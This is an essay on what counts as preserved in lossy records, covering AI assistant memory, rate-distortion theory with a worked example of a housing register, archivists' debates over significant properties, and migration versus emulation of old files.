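# What an AI system counts as preserved when it keeps a lossy record of people

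## Lossy records and the measure of what may be lost

A lossy record is a stored description from which nobody can fully recover the original. AI systems now keep such records about a great many people. Suppose someone talks to a chat assistant most days for a year about work, meals, a planned trip and a parent's illness. The assistant's software reduces those conversations to about a page of notes, which it uses whenever the person opens a new chat. The notes include the person's job title and the trip, but may leave out the parent's illness. Some rule determined which facts were kept, and the person has probably never seen it.

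The chatbot ChatGPT already keeps a lossy record of its users. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that condenses many past conversations into a memory, which users can inspect through a summary page. ChatGPT selects which details to include. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory does not retain every detail, and the summary may omit details that are "less relevant".

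It helps to distinguish four things. The original is whatever the record is about. The record is the page of notes. The reconstruction is what the system later produces from the notes, such as a restaurant suggestion or an answer to "what do you know about me?". The judge of fidelity is the person, test or formula that compares the reconstruction with the original and determines how bad each difference is.

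Whether a record counts as faithful also depends on what is taken as the original. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their data, and measured how much of each entry's wording also appeared in what the user had typed. On average, 84% of it appeared somewhere in the user's history, and the paper concluded that most of the memories represent the conversations faithfully. But the score is a share of the words in the memory, not of the words in the conversations, so it does not measure what ChatGPT dropped. An assistant that stored one sentence in the user's own words from a year of conversation would score 100%. The score also treats the transcript, rather than the person, as the original. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which may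 well be true of the person although the text does not quite support it.

Measuring what a memory loses requires classifying the original conversations as well as the memory entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) did this for health information, using 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and 7,051 memory entries from the same pool of users. The software had mostly dropped symptoms and kept background facts such as age and occupation. Symptoms were the main content of 16% of the health disclosures in the conversations but only 4% of those in the memory, while background facts rose from about 40% to 62%. These figures are approximate because a language model gave each item a single label, whatever its length. Symptoms that were kept could lose their timing, so a question about a passing complaint might become an entry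 about a "persistent dry cough". Zaman and Hoque give examples of this change but no count, so its frequency is unknown.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older system of saved memories. In each, the researchers could trace fewer than one in twenty entries to a user's request, and the software selected the rest automatically.

### The distortion measure

In lossy compression, an encoder turns the original into a shorter code, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction that need not match the original. JPEG photographs and MP3 recordings are everyday examples. A distortion measure is a rule that scores how much each difference between the original and the reconstruction counts as loss, and the score can be zero.

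The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the idea in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A continuously varying signal, such as a voice, would take infinitely many digits to specify exactly, so Shannon asked how much capacity a system needs to reproduce it within some tolerance. To score a reproduction, he wrote ρ(x, y) for how undesirable it is to receive y when the sender transmitted x. He scored a whole system by the average of ρ, weighting each pair by its probability.

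Shannon left the choice of ρ open. One can square the error at each instant, weight some frequencies more heavily than others, or, for speech, count the share of words that listeners get wrong. He thought that the structure of the ear and brain implicitly fixes the appropriate measures for speech and music, and he noted that the ear is relatively insensitive to phase (roughly, how the waves that make up a sound line up in time). An engineer can therefore discard a good deal of phase information without bothering listeners.

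Two of Shannon's remarks matter for records of people. The first is that ρ need not be symmetric, so receiving y for x may be worse than receiving x for y. The second is that, for messages made of separate symbols, such as text, the theory had "tacitly assumed an evaluation based on the frequency of errors". Counting errors is therefore also a choice of distortion measure, one that treats every error as equally bad.

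Once somebody has chosen a distortion measure, the theory gives a lower limit on the length of the record. The limit is the rate-distortion function:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average distortion at most D.

Here X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, and I(X; X̂) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. R(D) is the smallest mutual information among all systems that meet the fidelity requirement. No scheme that meets the requirement can use fewer than R(D) bits per item, and for very long sequences some schemes come arbitrarily close to that limit. The distortion measure is an input to this calculation, which does not test whether the measure is a good one.

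### One hundred residents

Suppose a housing office has a register of 100 residents, 3 of whom need step-free access, and someone replaces the register with the assumption that nobody does. The assumption takes no storage, because a program can apply it by default. It is right about 97 residents but wrong about all 3 for whom the question matters.

The limits for such a register are easy to compute. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, treats a list of independent yes/no facts, each true with probability p, where every error costs 1 and every correct entry costs 0. The rate-distortion function is then

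R(D) = H(p) − H(D), for D from 0 up to the smaller of p and 1 − p,

with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is the binary entropy, the average uncertainty about one such fact in bits. The reasoning behind the formula is short. Before anyone reads the record, the uncertainty about each fact is H(p). The cheapest record leaves as much of that uncertainty standing as the rules permit, and if the record may be wrong a fraction D of the time, the most it can leave is H(D). The record has to supply the difference.

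With p = 0.03, an exact record needs about 0.19 bits per person. If the office tolerates errors in 1% of entries, the limit falls to about 0.11 bits. At 3% it reaches zero, since the default assumption that nobody has the need already does that well. (These are limits for very long lists. A working code for only 100 people would need somewhat more.)

Krishnamachari also derives how errors are distributed in the smallest record that meets a given error rate, and for rare facts the distribution is lopsided. For the residents, his formula gives a record that misses about 33% of the people who need step-free access and wrongly flags about 0.02% of everyone else. About 98% of the errors fall on 3% of the people, so an overall error rate of 1% does not mean that each resident runs a 1% risk. This can happen without anyone intending it, because rare facts take the most bits to store and, if all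 errors count equally, dropping some of those facts saves the most bits per error.

Worst-group error, the highest error rate within any group, would reveal this failure. The assumption that nobody needs step-free access has an average error of 3% across everybody but a worst-group error of 100%. Krishnamachari makes a related point about individual sequences, which is that a requirement that holds only on average can hide catastrophic failures in particular cases.

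Suppose the office now requires an error rate of at most 1% in each of the two groups, those with the need and those without. The same minimisation gives a limit of about 0.16 bits per person. The average error is still 1%, as it was at 0.11 bits, but the errors are no longer concentrated among the people with the need. This change requires less than five extra bits per hundred residents.

| Record | Bits per person | Average error | Error among those with the need | Error among the rest |
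|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact register | 0.19 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with at most 1% error in each group | 0.16 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shortest with 1% average error | 0.11 | 1% | 33% | 0.02% |
| "Nobody needs it" | 0 | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| "Everybody needs it" | 0 | 97% | 0% | 100% |

The facts about the residents are the same in every row, but which record is best depends on how ρ weighs the errors. Shannon's ρ may be asymmetric, and a missed need is plainly worse than an unnecessary ramp. If it is more than about 32 times worse, "everybody needs it" in the last row becomes the best record that takes no storage, although it is wrong about 97 residents.

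Worst-group error also has problems. Someone has to define the groups first, and if the office never asked about a particular need, the register has no column for it and no error rate can be calculated for the residents who have it. It is also unclear how finely to divide people. If each person becomes a group of one, the rule requires an exact record of everyone, which leaves no room for compression.

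### What an instruction to preserve leaves out

Choosing a distortion measure is part of the larger question of what an AI system should bring about or avoid. A value specification is the objective, rules or written principles that define this. It may be a score that developers use in training or a page of prose. Assistants' memories provide small working examples of both kinds.

OpenAI names three aims for memory: to carry useful context forward, to follow the user's preferences and constraints, and to stay current. Its evaluations pose questions whose right answer depends on something in the user's past. If a vegetarian asks for help planning meals, for example, the suggestions should be vegetarian. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, by the company's figures, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, adherence to preferences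 from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These gains are real, but they only measure how well the system reconstructs what it needs for the questions the evaluators thought to ask. A fact that no test question touches can disappear from the memory without lowering any score, so its loss is acceptable under the test, even though nobody wrote that down as a rule.

Anthropic has written rules for some of what its assistant Claude leaves out of memory. By default, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religious beliefs or politics. Users can allow it to, and Claude will then take a gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers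 and immigration status as facts that Claude never saves, even on request. These omissions are deliberate, because a stored fact can also harm the person it describes.

In OpenAI's test, an assistant should carry forward what a person cannot or will not eat, but under Anthropic's default it leaves this out of the record if the reason is an allergy. Both companies want an assistant that knows its users, but they weigh the loss of this information differently, each for a sensible reason.

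An instruction such as "preserve people" identifies an original but gives no distortion measure, meaning a rule for how much each difference between the original and the record matters. A system could keep everyone's name and date of birth, or their genomes, or their letters and recordings, or the living people with their plans and friendships intact, and each result would be perfect under some measure. Even a blank page would be a perfect record of anyone under a measure that assigns zero distortion to every difference.

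A capable AI would perhaps grasp the meaning as readily as a human reader does in extreme cases, such as the blank page, which few people would accept. But people who agree on the phrase can still disagree about the cases in between, as the allergy example shows, and a system that has to act will still use some measure of what may be lost. If the specification doesn't provide one, the measure comes from the training score, the test questions, or the amount of storage available.

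The same gap appears in very different settings. Digital archivists have tried to list a file's significant properties, the features that must survive for the file to count as preserved, and have argued over whether to convert old files or imitate the machines that ran them. Image compressors can shrink a face to so few bits that the decoder has to invent detail. Researchers build language-model copies of survey respondents. Assistants summarise their users' instructions, and other systems summarise what a whole public thinks. In Arizona, a dead man's family used AI to have him address a court. People also disagree about whether a powerful AI that kept humans only as brain scans would have preserved them. No single field studies these cases together, and the likeness between a brain scan and a housing register has yet to be established. The archivists are a good place to begin because they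 have tried to write down what must survive.

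## Archivists' attempts to list what must survive in a digital file

Computer files depend on software and machines that go out of use. To keep a 1995 document readable in 2045, an archive has to convert the file to a newer format or emulate the old machine, and either can change what the reader sees. Archivists therefore have to decide which changes they can accept. Since the 1990s, many have tried to do this by listing the features that must survive.

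Becker's *Metaphors We Work By* (2018) begins its account with a 1996 report by a task force on digital archiving. The task force argued that knowing how to preserve a digital object depends partly on "being able to discriminate the essential features of what needs to be preserved". Archivists later settled on the term "significant properties" for these features.

A list of significant properties works roughly like a distortion measure, in that only the loss of a listed feature counts against the archive. Archivists do not describe their lists this way, and the lists are cruder than Shannon's ρ because most of them record only whether a feature matters, not how much. Even so, they were hard to write. Becker describes years of acrimonious dispute that was never resolved.

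### Three definitions

The term "significant properties" comes from Cedars, a British project on digital preservation in university libraries that ran from 1998 to 2002. One of its definitions is the technical characteristics that an archive agrees are most important to keep over time. Cedars added that archives would have to use their judgement, considering their own responsibilities and their users' needs.

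In 2002, Margaret Hedstrom and Christopher Lee defined significant properties as those that affect the "quality, usability, rendering, and behavior" of digital objects. Their definition does not mention archives. InSPECT, a later British project, adopted Andrew Wilson's 2007 definition, under which significant properties are the characteristics an archive must preserve so that an object stays accessible, usable and meaningful, and so that people can still accept it as evidence of what it purports to record.

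These definitions give different answers about the same file, such as an e-mail with one sentence in red type. Under Hedstrom and Lee's definition, the colour is significant because it affects how the message looks. Under Cedars's definition, it is significant if the archive agrees that it is. Under InSPECT's, it is significant if the message would lose meaning, usefulness or value as evidence without it.

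Hedstrom and Lee's definition excludes almost nothing. The undated draft notes *Significant Properties And Authentic Transformations* point out that every byte of a file can affect what appears on the screen, so an archive that followed this definition would have to keep the whole file. The other two definitions allow an archive to drop things, but only after somebody has judged what matters. Wilson's *InSPECT Significant Properties Report* (2007) found widespread agreement that significant properties were important, but no consensus on which properties qualified.

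### InSPECT's list for e-mail

The InSPECT project (Investigating the Significant Properties of Electronic Content over Time) tried to turn the idea into a working method. It ran from March 2007 to March 2009 with money from JISC, which funds digital technology in British universities. InSPECT's *Digital Preservation Initiatives* says that unless archives could define significant properties "in a rigorous and measurable manner", they would have "no objective framework" for choosing a preservation strategy or for asserting that their collections were still authentic. InSPECT's *Significant properties and digital preservation* adds that an archive can work faster and more cheaply if it concentrates on the essential properties instead of maintaining everything.

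*The concept of significant properties* (Montague and Nicchiarelli, 2010) describes the method, which the team revised once. An evaluator picks a type of file and breaks it down into its technical elements. For each element, the evaluator works out its purpose, what users would expect it to let them do, and which broader function that serves. The team adapted this procedure from a framework John Gero devised in 1990 for engineers who redesign existing systems. The evaluator also studies what stakeholders need from the files, then matches the two analyses to produce the list (Low, 2011, *A literature review*).

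InSPECT sorted properties into five categories, which go back to a 1999 study of Dutch government records by Jeff Rothenberg and Tora Bikson. In an e-mail, the content is the words, and the context is who wrote to whom and when. The structure includes links to earlier messages and attached files. Appearance means fonts, colours and layout, and behaviour is what the message does when someone uses it, such as opening a web page from a link. A later Dutch project found that the importance of each category varies with the type of record, so appearance might hardly matter for an e-mail but be vital for a text document. None of the categories obviously covers what a file is for, as the blog post *significant properties workshop report* (2008) pointed out.

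In *Significant Properties Testing Report*, Knight (2009) began the analysis of e-mail with nine questions. Two concerned what the author meant to communicate and where the message stores it. The other seven concerned the message's history: who created it, when, in what software environment and for whom, when it arrived, by what route, and how it relates to earlier messages. Knight then identified 31 possible header elements in the technical standards for e-mail and matched each one's function to the questions.

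The best-known result of this work is a count of 28 properties of e-mails "that must be preserved", which the archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo quotes from a 2008 InSPECT document. Knight's report of March 2009 counts 14 properties in the header and 50 in the body of the message, and makes the weaker claim that their value depends on the situation. The header properties include the account name before the @ sign, the domain after it, the display name, the subject line, the dates of sending and receipt, the route between mail servers, and an identifier that ties a reply to the message it answers.

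Knight also proposed seven core items as the minimum needed to establish that a message is authentic and intact. The table below sorts these and the other properties into the five categories. Knight's report classes the header properties as context or structure, and the table's rows for content, appearance and behaviour extend the scheme to the message body.

| Category | The core set keeps | The core set leaves out |
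|---|---|---|
| Content | The words of the message | Nothing |
| Context | E-mail addresses, subject line, delivery route | Display names, date sent, date received, keywords |
| Structure | Attachments, and whether each person was the sender, a main recipient or copied in | The message's identifier and its links to earlier messages |
| Appearance | Nothing | Fonts, colours, layout |
| Behaviour | Nothing | Clickable links in formatted text |

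Much of this is reasonable, since few historians will need to know the font of an e-mail about room bookings. But suppose a university department writes to a lecturer, "We will not renew your contract", with the word "not" struck through. The core set keeps the message without formatting, so all six words survive without the line through "not", and the archived message means the opposite of what the lecturer read. It would still get a perfect score on a measure of shared wording, like the one that Dash and colleagues applied to ChatGPT's memories. Knight's longer list marks deleted text as significant because that formatting has an unambiguous meaning, but an archive that kept only the minimum would lose it.

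The core set also omits the date of sending. A message in a recipient's inbox carries a record of its route, with times, but the copy in the sender's "sent" folder does not. If the archive received the department's copy of the letter, it could follow the core set exactly and discard the only date on it, although one of Knight's nine questions was when the author wrote or sent the message.

Knight described two positions on how much of an e-mail's formatting to preserve. The minimal position keeps only the visible characters, since some recipients read their mail in programs that show nothing else. The maximal position keeps all formatting, because any of it might carry meaning. Knight's example is a message asking for comments on "the text highlighted in red". Without the colour, a reader can still understand the request but can't tell which text it refers to. Knight thought that there were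 examples to support both positions, and suggested using software rules to select what to keep according to the message and the curator's aims. A curator who valued an e-mail as art would keep all eight of the report's classes of formatting, while one who wanted only the information would keep fewer.

The 2008 list of 28 items applied to e-mails in general. By 2009 the list depended on what a particular curator wanted from a particular message, so the method could no longer produce it from the file type alone.

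The list was useful for checking software. Knight ran three programs that export e-mail from Microsoft Outlook and compared the results with the originals. From a mailing-list archive of 1,585 messages, Aperture produced 1,020 messages and no attachments. Outport reproduced the text of plain messages with 99% accuracy but dropped the links between messages in a thread. Knight still concluded that Outport had correctly maintained the significant properties, perhaps because it could export the complete header in a different format. Even with a written list, an evaluator had to decide whether a missing item counted as a failure.

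### Whether such a list can be objective

Yeo published the best-known objection in 2010. In the passages that Becker quotes, Yeo argues that attempts to measure significant properties leave "little space for recognising subjectivity or fuzziness" and assume that aspects of people's experience of a document can be codified once and for all. Yeo thought that people who hope for canonical lists want an objective basis for selection, and that no such basis exists.

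Yeo also complained, in Low's summary, that some projects drew up properties for file formats when users care about genres. A scanned love letter and a scanned circuit diagram may both be TIFF images, and software can report the same properties for both, such as width in pixels. But a reader of the letter may care about the colour of the ink, while an engineer may care only about which lines connect, so a longer list of TIFF properties would not settle what to keep.

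Yeo thought the lists were too mechanical, but Kevin Bradley had criticized the idea in 2007 for not being mechanical enough. Bradley wanted properties that a machine could read and act on automatically, and thought the concept was unproductive without them. In practice, according to Low's account of the argument, people ended up either with properties too broad to guide any selection or with a demand to keep everything. Both Yeo and Bradley had noticed that an archive could not derive its selection from the files.

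InSPECT had partly conceded this in *Deciding factors*, which says that no definitive assessment of value can apply to everyone, and that individuals, institutions and communities assign value from outside. This is in tension with the project's hope for an objective framework, though the two are compatible if measuring a property is kept separate from deciding that it matters. For example, a program can establish that some text is red, but that measurement doesn't determine whether the colour should matter to the archive.

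Dappert and Farquhar (2009), in *Significance Is in the Eye of the Stakeholder*, build on this separation. They argue that keeping every aspect of an object can be too expensive, impossible or even undesirable, so custodians have to protect the most significant characteristics at the expense of lesser ones. Stakeholders decide which are which. Montague and Nicchiarelli repeat one of their examples, a number formatted in red. The author may have just liked the colour, in which case little is lost if it turns black. But accountants also use red for negative numbers, and then a change to black makes a loss look like a profit. A custodian can't always tell from the number alone which case applies, so a stakeholder has to say.

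Dappert and Farquhar also distinguish a property, such as "colour", from a characteristic, which is a property together with its value, such as "colour: red". An archive can preserve only characteristics. Without this distinction, a converted spreadsheet in which every number is black could pass a test for preserving colour, because it still has that property, even though it has lost the information that some of the numbers were red.

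"Significance Is in the Eye of the Stakeholder" argues against the claim that significance lies in the file, but it does not settle whose judgment an archive should use when stakeholders disagree. An accountant, a graphic designer and a court may each attach significance to different parts of the same spreadsheet.

### Properties as requirements

Becker accepts that people attribute significance but still wants archives to record it. Becker thinks much of the dispute arose because both sides confused the goal of preservation with the means. The usual definitions describe parts of a file that an archive must keep, but a reader sees only what software produces by processing the file. The National Archives of Australia had earlier called this result a "performance".

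The length of a document is a simple example. The program usually computes the number of pages in an editable text when someone opens it, rather than reading a number stored in the file or the software. An archive can therefore keep every bit of the file and still show later readers a different number of pages.

Becker therefore treats significant properties as requirements. They let curators state a shared understanding of what counts as an authentic reproduction. A good requirement describes the result without prescribing a format or program. For the lecturer's e-mail, the requirement might be that a reader can tell which words the sender struck out. The archive could meet it by keeping the formatting, by putting those words in brackets with a note, or by storing a picture of the message. The core set instead specifies what to store, and an archive could store all of it and still mislead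 the reader.

Once curators have agreed on requirements, software can sometimes check whether files meet them. Becker reports that, in work with Stephan Bauer on a collection of photographs in raw camera formats, algorithms could measure every property the curators had judged significant. So every property on a list can be measurable even if the list is not objective in the sense that Yeo attacked. The example covers one kind of file in one setting, though. Photographs are relatively easy to measure, and it is harder to imagine an algorithm that checks whether a reader would still find a letter sarcastic.

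Lists meant to apply across file formats also face a technical objection. *Significant Properties And Authentic Transformations* gives the example of an image's width. Some images are grids of pixels, and others are instructions for drawing shapes, which have no fixed number of pixels. The word "width" can apply to both, but anyone recording a value must choose a unit and a way of displaying the image. The notes argue that a list precise enough to compare every format becomes another format that archivists would have to maintain. This counts against a universal catalogue, though it doesn't rule out Becker's requirements for particular collections.

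Becker also accuses Yeo of conflating different projects. Yeo had criticised InSPECT together with work by Mark Guttenbrunner, a researcher in Austria, as though both sought definitive lists for broad classes of object. According to Becker, only InSPECT did. Guttenbrunner and colleagues took a given set of objects, including console video games, and identified what mattered to stakeholders in a particular context. Yeo also mentioned a registry from Planets, a European project that built preservation tools. Becker replies that the registry recorded what software could measure, regardless of whether it was significant.

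Becker has a stake in this dispute, having led the development of the Planets planning tool and written papers with Guttenbrunner. But the distinction is fair, because a list that curators draw up for their own collection makes a smaller claim than a list for every e-mail in the world. Yeo's objection still applies to the larger claim, which Becker does not try to defend. If anything, Becker overstates how general InSPECT's lists were, since Knight's e-mail report had already begun to vary its lists with the curator's purpose.

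InSPECT's method remained in use after the argument ended. Preservation professionals adapted it for spreadsheets and wrote a report on their work. *On The Significant Properties of Spreadsheets* (2021) reviews that report and finds its account of the method hard to follow in places.

### Choosing the people to preserve for

In March 2008, before a meeting on significant properties, the Digital Curation Centre, a British advisory body, published a blog post with questions about the concept, including "for whom?" and "for what purposes?"

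Under the main international standard for digital archives, the reference model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS, or ISO 14721), each archive names a designated community, the group of users for whom it undertakes to keep information understandable. The choice affects how much the archive has to keep. If the community consists of working oceanographers, a table of sea temperatures may need little explanation. If it includes schoolchildren, the archive must also keep an account of what the columns mean and how the instruments worked.

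A community can also contain people with different needs. Knight and Pennock (2009), in *Data Without Meaning*, name four kinds of stakeholder in a piece of digital research: the person who created it, researchers who want to build on it, tutors who want to teach with it, and the institution that looks after it. Legal records call for caution about any loss, while a funding body may be satisfied if the intellectual content survives. Knight and Pennock add that copyright and money limit what an archive can keep. A publisher may own the typography of an article whose author owns the words, and a small archive may lack the staff to check its conversions. They conclude that researchers could not yet unambiguously define the significant properties of their own work.

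The 2025 edition of the OAIS standard addresses the question of purpose by adding preservation objectives, which are specific, achievable aims that people should be able to carry out with the preserved information. For the lecturer's e-mail, an objective might be to establish what the department decided and on what date. The archive can test this by giving someone the stored message. The core set would fail twice, because the struck-out word reads as part of the sentence and the date is missing. Testing against objectives can therefore find losses that a list of parts can miss, although, like OpenAI's test questions for memory, it finds only the losses that somebody thought to check.

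The National Library of Australia reached a similar position in a different way. Montague and Nicchiarelli describe a 2009 paper by Andrew Stawowczyk Long, who thought that defining every significant property was too long and complex a job for a collecting institution. Long suggested that the library first settle its preservation intent, meaning what it wants to keep a collection for, and then consider the properties in that light. The creator's intentions would help guide the choice. The library later wrote statements of preservation intent for its digital collections, which Colin Webb, David Pearson and Paul Koerbin described in a 2013 article, *"Oh, You Wanted Us to Preserve That?!"* The title refers to the risk that the people who run the storage may never have heard from the people who chose the material. A written statement lets the two groups discuss their disagreements before anything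 is lost.

All these approaches depend on whom the archive chooses to ask. *Significant Properties And Authentic Transformations* doubts that archivists should decide what is significant, and would hand the decision to readers and users as soon as possible. It suggests that users already reveal some of their preferences through the formats they choose for saving their work. But this evidence comes only from people who create or use files now. Archivists cannot consult future readers, whose interests may be hard to guess. A historian in 2090 might study how office workers used coloured text, which a minimal archive of e-mail would have removed.

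The people a record describes are also easy to overlook. Knight and Pennock's four kinds of stakeholder create, use or look after the material, and there is no category for the people it describes. If two managers exchange e-mails about an employee's illness, InSPECT's questions cover the author, recipients and route of each message, but not the person it is about. The employee has an interest in whether the archive keeps the note that a diagnosis turned out to be wrong, and perhaps in the archive keeping none of the exchange.

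Preserving more can also harm people. Knight's core set records whether a recipient was copied in openly or secretly, through the "Bcc" field. Knight notes that a sender may use this field because the other recipients are not supposed to know. A historian would value this information, but the person secretly copied in might not want it revealed. Both may have good reasons, but an archive that names only historians as its designated community will consider only the historian's.

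Becker's discussion of systems design mentions a tradition in which some writers stress that relations among stakeholders can be political and even coercive, so designers need a fair procedure for deciding whose concerns a project should include. Archives need the same kind of procedure when they define a designated community, because choosing whom to consult partly determines what must survive. A fair procedure matters more when the record is of a person, because a person, unlike a file, has interests.

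## Converting a file, emulating its machine, and proving a copy authentic

Once an archive has decided what must survive, it still has to keep the file readable after the software that opens it stops working. The two main methods are migration, which converts the file to a newer format, and emulation, which keeps the original bits and imitates the old machine.

Suppose a social worker wrote a four-page assessment of a family in 1992, in Word 2.0 on a Windows 3.1 PC. One sentence is in bold. On page 2 the social worker typed "see page 3". The date at the top is a field that the program fills in from the computer's clock. Marked revisions in the file show that the first draft said the father "hit" his son, and that a manager changed this to "argued with".

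### One document, two methods

A migration program reads a file in the old format, identifies what each part represents, finds the nearest equivalent in the new format, and writes a new file. If the archive converts the assessment to PDF, the words, bold type and general layout should survive, though almost none of the original bits will. Page breaks may move, especially if the new computer lacks the original font, and the passage that "see page 3" refers to may end up on page 4.

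The loss of the manager's revision or the original date is harder to spot. In *An Approach to the Preservation of Digital Records* (2002), which set out a method for the National Archives of Australia, Heslop, Davis and Wilson point out that PDF can preserve the visible page but drop embedded information about authorship and changes. Nothing on the converted page would suggest that anyone had revised it. If the converter fills in the date field from its own clock, an assessment from 1992 will carry the date of its conversion, and a later reader may have no reason to doubt it.

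Emulation leaves the file unchanged. The archive stores the file's bits along with copies of Word 2.0 and Windows 3.1, and checks that nothing changes when it copies them to new disks. A programmer writes an emulator, which makes a new computer carry out instructions as the 1992 PC did. The reader starts Windows 3.1 inside the emulator and opens the assessment in Word. The revisions are still there, and the pages should break where they used to if the archive kept the fonts. The screen, keyboard and speed will differ from the original PC's.

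But the date can still be wrong. Word fills in the field from the computer's clock, as it did in 1992, so a properly working emulation may show today's date on the assessment. A reader who doesn't know which command displays the revisions could also miss them. Heslop and colleagues worried about this kind of difficulty, and imagined a researcher in 2050 having to learn DOS commands to read records from the early 1990s.

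Neither method recovers the date the social worker sent the assessment. For that, the archive would need a copy of what the social worker sent, or a note somebody made at the time.

### Rothenberg's case for emulation

Rothenberg (1999), in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, argued that preserving a document means retaining its meaning, and that different readers find meaning in different features. A conversion that seems trivial to a casual reader may be disastrous for a scholar, a historian or a lawyer. Someone who wants to know what the council decided about the family will not miss the revisions, but the son, reading his file as an adult, may care most about the change from "hit" to "argued with".

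An archive that relies on migration has to convert its files again whenever their format becomes obsolete. Because nobody can predict future software, the archive can't know when that will happen or how difficult the conversion will be. Rothenberg compared repeated conversion to translating Homer into modern English by way of every language spoken in between. He also distrusted automatic converters, because a faulty one could corrupt a whole collection without anyone noticing.

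His alternative was to keep the bits and run the original software because, in his words, "the only way to tell what a program really does is to run it." He thought that nobody had an adequate way to describe everything that even a simple word-processor document can do, so an archive could not record the behaviour and rebuild it later.

Rothenberg argued that an archive should imitate the computer rather than Word because engineers need an exact specification to build a computer, whereas a program can work without a full description of its behaviour. People do not come with a specification either, which matters later for brain emulation. One emulator specification also serves every program and document that used the same kind of machine, and engineers can test an emulator by running old programs on it.

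Each document would come with the file and all the software it needs, a specification for building the emulator, and a plain-text explanation of what the package is and how to open it. Documents could share the parts they have in common.

Earlier emulators had let IBM's 360 computers run programs written for the older 7090/94, and Apple's PowerPC machines run software for the earlier 68000 chips. Rothenberg acknowledged that these emulators ran on computers their designers already knew, so they did not show that anyone could specify an emulator for a computer that did not yet exist.

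Rothenberg also conceded that the list of attributes needed to reproduce an old machine in every respect is "unbounded", so an archive has to accept some variation. He sensibly suggested tolerating roughly as much as users already saw between computers of the period with different monitors, keyboards and disk drives. But the emulator specification still has to cover the attributes that somebody considers relevant. Like migration, emulation therefore needs a list of what matters, but its list describes a machine, and an archive can use it for thousands of documents.

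### Bearman's reply

Three months later, Bearman (1999) objected in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records* that Rothenberg was "fundamentally trying to preserve the wrong thing". Rothenberg wanted to keep an information system working, while Bearman wanted to keep records, by which he meant evidence of what people had done.

Bearman's example was an employer's personnel database. The records are the transactions that went into it, such as a promotion or a new retirement plan, and those that came out, such as payslips and annual benefits reports. Suppose an archive captures the database at 12:15.32 one afternoon and emulates the whole system fifty years later. In his view, it still has no records of anyone's employment. It can produce a payslip that looks like one the system might have issued, but it doesn't have the payslip the system did issue. The archive should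 capture each transaction when it happens, with its context, and move those records to new formats over time.

Bearman thought Rothenberg's claim that translation always loses information was plausible but beside the point. To show that a loss mattered, Rothenberg would have to say which characteristics a record needs to serve as evidence, and whether conversion damages them. Bearman added that emulation involves a far more complex translation than migration, which moves a record forward one format at a time. Emulation also depends on technical details that software companies keep secret. These secrets already make migration expensive and unreliable, and Bearman considered them an "absolute barrier" to emulation decades later. He did accept that emulation might have a place for records that are themselves programs.

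Rothenberg takes the original to be the document as its first readers could see and use it, while Bearman takes it to be a transaction between people. Bearman's approach handles the assessment's date much better, because an archive that captured the letter as it was sent would also have its date. It does less well with the manager's revision, which survives only if somebody treated an edit to a draft as a transaction worth recording. It is also little help to an archive that receives a box of disks from an office that closed years ago. For payroll, though, Bearman seems clearly right, since a working copy of the system is a poor substitute for the payslips.

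Granger (2000), in *Emulation as a Digital Preservation Strategy*, saw some merit in all of Rothenberg's complaints about migration but asked what he was comparing it with. So much of emulation was still unbuilt that nobody could say whether it would be cheaper. Granger also thought Rothenberg's standard too absolute, since libraries had long accepted microfilm, which loses the colour and texture of a page. He thought Bearman was a little hard on Rothenberg for not anticipating archivists' specialised idea of a record.

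### How archives came to use both

Migration was the usual choice for a long time. Granger wrote in 2000 that it was the only serious candidate for large archives and that no major archive would adopt emulation as its main strategy. Fowler (2012), in *Incorporating emulation into a business-as-usual digital preservation workflow*, agreed that most effort had gone into migration. Fowler's company, which sold archiving software, had just added emulation to its product as an alternative.

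Emulation has been most attractive where people want to use the software itself. *Emulation in Practice*, a student paper on the two decades after 1999, covers a computer museum and the restoration of *Unfolding Object*, a software artwork by John F. Simon Jr. *Conceptions of Emulation, Migration, and Related Concepts in Digital Preservation Literature* (Swails, 2009) describes a rule proposed by Raymond Lorie of IBM, that programs need full emulation because their functions matter, but data files don't because what matters is their intellectual content. The rule is helpful, but the assessment doesn't fit it neatly because its date field is in effect a tiny program inside a document.

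Archives can also combine conversion and emulation. *Remote Emulation for Migration Services in a Distributed Preservation Framework*, by von Suchodoletz, Rechert and Valizada, proposes converting files in bulk on emulated old systems. Word 2.0 would open the assessment inside an emulator and save it in a format that newer software could read. The program that wrote the file is less likely than another program to misread it, though it could still put the wrong date in the field. Rothenberg had expected something similar and wanted emulators to let readers extract a document's content for conversion.

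The National Archives of Australia also moved in this direction. In 2002 Heslop and colleagues there called it unrealistic to preserve old hardware and software for viewing records. In 2020 Mifsud, from the archives' policy section, asked for examples of emulation used in bulk migration in *Seeking examples of Migration through Emulation*. The archives were exploring it as a way to get information out of inaccessible systems, some of which still ran on decades-old hardware. The 2025 edition of the OAIS standard, ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, now explicitly describes preservation techniques besides migration. These scattered reports don't show how many archives use each method, but they suggest that the choice between them in 1999 was less exclusive than either side made it sound.

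### Source, process and performance

Heslop and colleagues divided a digital record into a source, a process and a performance, which is useful for comparing the two methods. For the assessment, the source is the data file, the process is the hardware and software that interpret it, and the performance is what appears on the screen. The performance ends when the reader closes the file, and opening the file again creates a new performance, which may differ slightly on another computer.

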